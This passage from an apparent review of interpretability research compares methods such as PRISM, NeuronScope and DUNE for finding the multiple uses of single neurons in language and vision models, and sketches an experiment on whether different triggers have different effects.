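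PRISM, which writes five descriptions per neuron, was tested on 60 neurons in each of two models. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for GPT-Explain, an earlier method that writes one description per neuron. But PRISM had five attempts at each neuron instead of one, and even the best of five descriptions written for other neurons scored 0.65, slightly more than GPT-Explain. The average over all five descriptions is a fairer comparison, and PRISM's average was 0.65, almost the same as GPT-Explain's score. In Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM's average was 0.52, when guessing would score 0.5.

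These results suggest that at least one of the five descriptions usually captures something real, but they don't show that a typical neuron has more than one use. PRISM always forms five groups and relies on similar descriptions to reveal that a neuron has one use, as in its example of a neuron for which almost every description mentions units of time. PRISM's vectors also describe the whole passage rather than what activated the neuron, so a neuron that fires for "hours" could end up with separate groups for recipes and sports reports.

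*NeuronScope* groups explanations instead of passages. GPT-4o reads the passages that most activate a neuron, writes broad explanations of what they have in common, and breaks these into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when the symbol # appears in a comment". HDBSCAN groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites one condition from each group up to five times. After each round, it keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

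The researchers found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more uses than other neurons. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. The baseline was the same method without rewriting, so the gain doesn't show that several explanations predict a neuron better than one.

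### Why the level of activation matters

A neuron's uses may differ in how strongly they activate it. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neuron activations on texts with known labels, such as news articles about business, sport or technology. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector. They found that a neuron's activations for one kind of text roughly follow a bell curve. In Llama-3.2-3B, this held for at least 91 per cent of neurons on each of five datasets, allowing for a deviation of up to 10 per cent from a perfect curve.

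For coordinates that respond strongly to a topic, the curves for different topics often had different centres and overlapped little. Coordinate 1525, for example, had middling values for articles about technology. Articles near the upper end of that range also dealt with business, such as subscription plans, and some near the lower end touched on sport or world news. Such a coordinate always adds along the same axis, so only the amount distinguishes the topics. A first principal component would give the axis but would not show that different positions along it correspond to different topics.

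Haider and colleagues assign each topic a range of activations within a chosen number of standard deviations of the topic's average. Suppressing only the activations in a topic's range damaged other topics less than suppressing the whole coordinate did, by up to 25 percentage points (up to 14 in Llama).

The benefit depends on how far apart the curves are. The range within one standard deviation of a topic's average covers 68 per cent of its values. If another topic's average is one standard deviation higher, the range also covers 48 per cent of that topic's values. If it is two standard deviations higher, the figure falls to 16 per cent.

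The same arithmetic shows when a summary fitted only to the strongest cases will miss a weaker use. Suppose a neuron has two equally common uses, and the sizes of its contributions follow bell curves of equal width for the two uses. A researcher keeps the 50 images with the largest contributions out of 1,000, as Bu and Gandelsman did. The weaker use will supply about five of those 50 images if its average contribution is one standard deviation lower than the other's, and usually none if it is two standard deviations lower.

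Passages that activate a neuron weakly are harder to interpret. When the PRISM researchers used passages from the lowest quarter of activations, the best description for each GPT-2 XL neuron scored 0.69, about the same as with randomly chosen passages. With passages from the top quarter, it scored 0.85, the same as with the top 1 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the test. It gives higher scores to descriptions of texts that activate the neuron more than random text does, so a correct description of a use with weak activation would score badly.

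DUNE's results for Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, show a similar pattern. A judge saw four passages that activated a subunit and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When the four passages reached at least 75 per cent of the subunit's maximum activation and the fifth fell below that threshold, success rose to 38.3 per cent. The subunits thus have themes that are recognisable near maximum activation but less so at weaker activations.

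### How many uses does a neuron have?

The number of groups depends heavily on choices that the researchers make.

| Method | Inputs per neuron | What it groups | What sets the number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron embeddings (Foote) | Up to 100 passages, at 75% of maximum activation or more | Readings times weights | A distance at which groups stop merging |
| DUNE (Bağcı and colleagues) | 400,000 tokens in the main experiment | Readings times weights | A minimum group size, 1,000 in the main experiment |
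| Polysemanticity index (Gupta and Kumar) | 50 image patches | CLIP's vectors for the patches | The best separation among two to five groups |
| PRISM (*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*) | 1,000 passages from the top 1% | A language model's vectors for the passages | Always five |
| *NeuronScope* | The most activating passages | Pieces of written explanations | A minimum group size of two |

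In DINOv2, DUNE produced about four subunits per unit on average from 60,000 tokens and eight from 400,000. Lowering the minimum group size from 1,000 to 750 raised the average from eight to 11.4. In Gemma, with a minimum size of 250, the average was about 26. Bağcı and colleagues chose these settings partly to match the size of the sparse autoencoders in their comparisons, so the averages are not estimates of how many uses a unit has. The groups are repeatable under fixed settings, though. Subunits from three runs on the same data had an average similarity of about 92 per cent.

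A clustering method can also split one broad concept into several narrower ones. *NeuronScope* gives three explanations for a neuron in layer 5 of Llama: the name "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each explanation is a special case of the next, and counting them as three concepts overstates how mixed the neuron is. An older method described the same neuron in one phrase, as responding to the names of certain American cities, often ones with universities.

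Other splits are harder to fit under a single theme. DUNE divided one unit in Gemma into 24 subunits, and descriptions are available for eight. Three of these respond to web page code, fonts and the first lines of scripts, which might all belong to a general programming theme. Others respond to discussions of whiteness as a social identity, to the Middle East and to cell biology. No obvious theme covers all of these, although they could share a concept that has no familiar name.

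### Do different triggers have different effects?

DUNE's subunits can't differ in the direction of their direct effect, because the method adds them together before any later part of the network uses them. In the earlier example, the dog subunit and the violin subunit change the same coordinate.

Even so, subunits can be useful for changing a model's behaviour. Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove an object, such as a cake, from captions written by LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. They set to zero the subunits that most increased the model's preference for answering "yes" over "no" when asked whether the object was present. In the most effective version, the object disappeared from 69 per cent of captions, while 56 per cent of the other objects remained. In the best result with the original units, the object was removed from 55 per cent of captions and 41 per cent of the other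 objects remained.

The improvement doesn't mean that each subunit has its own output direction, because it could come from acting on the right images. Setting a dog subunit to zero changes the unit mostly on pictures of dogs, whereas setting the whole unit to zero also changes it on pictures of violins. The intervention also covered subunits from many units at once, and a combination of coordinates can form a direction that no single unit has.

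To find out whether different triggers have different effects, a researcher would need to measure both for the same neurons. In CLIP, the experiment could work like this:

1. For each neuron, choose images from the whole range of activation. Use half of them to form groups and keep the other half for measurement.
2. Record how much each earlier attention head and neuron adds to the neuron's input, and cluster the images by these amounts. Unlike products for single coordinates, these amounts don't depend on the axes of the residual stream.
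3. Assign each of the remaining images to the nearest group. Compute the neuron's second-order effect on each one and scale it to length one, so that only its direction counts.
4. Average the effects in each group and measure the angles between the averages.
5. Shuffle the group labels many times and repeat step 4, to see what angles chance would produce.

If the angles were small and no larger than after shuffling, the neuron would have several triggers but one main output direction. CLIP neuron 2914, with its cars and boats, seems to be an example. Larger angles would mean that later heads pass on the neuron's output differently for different triggers.

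A researcher could repeat the experiment with indirect effects, measured as changes in all the class scores. The two versions could give different results, because later neurons may respond differently to cars and boats even if the later heads pass on the neuron's output in the same direction for both.
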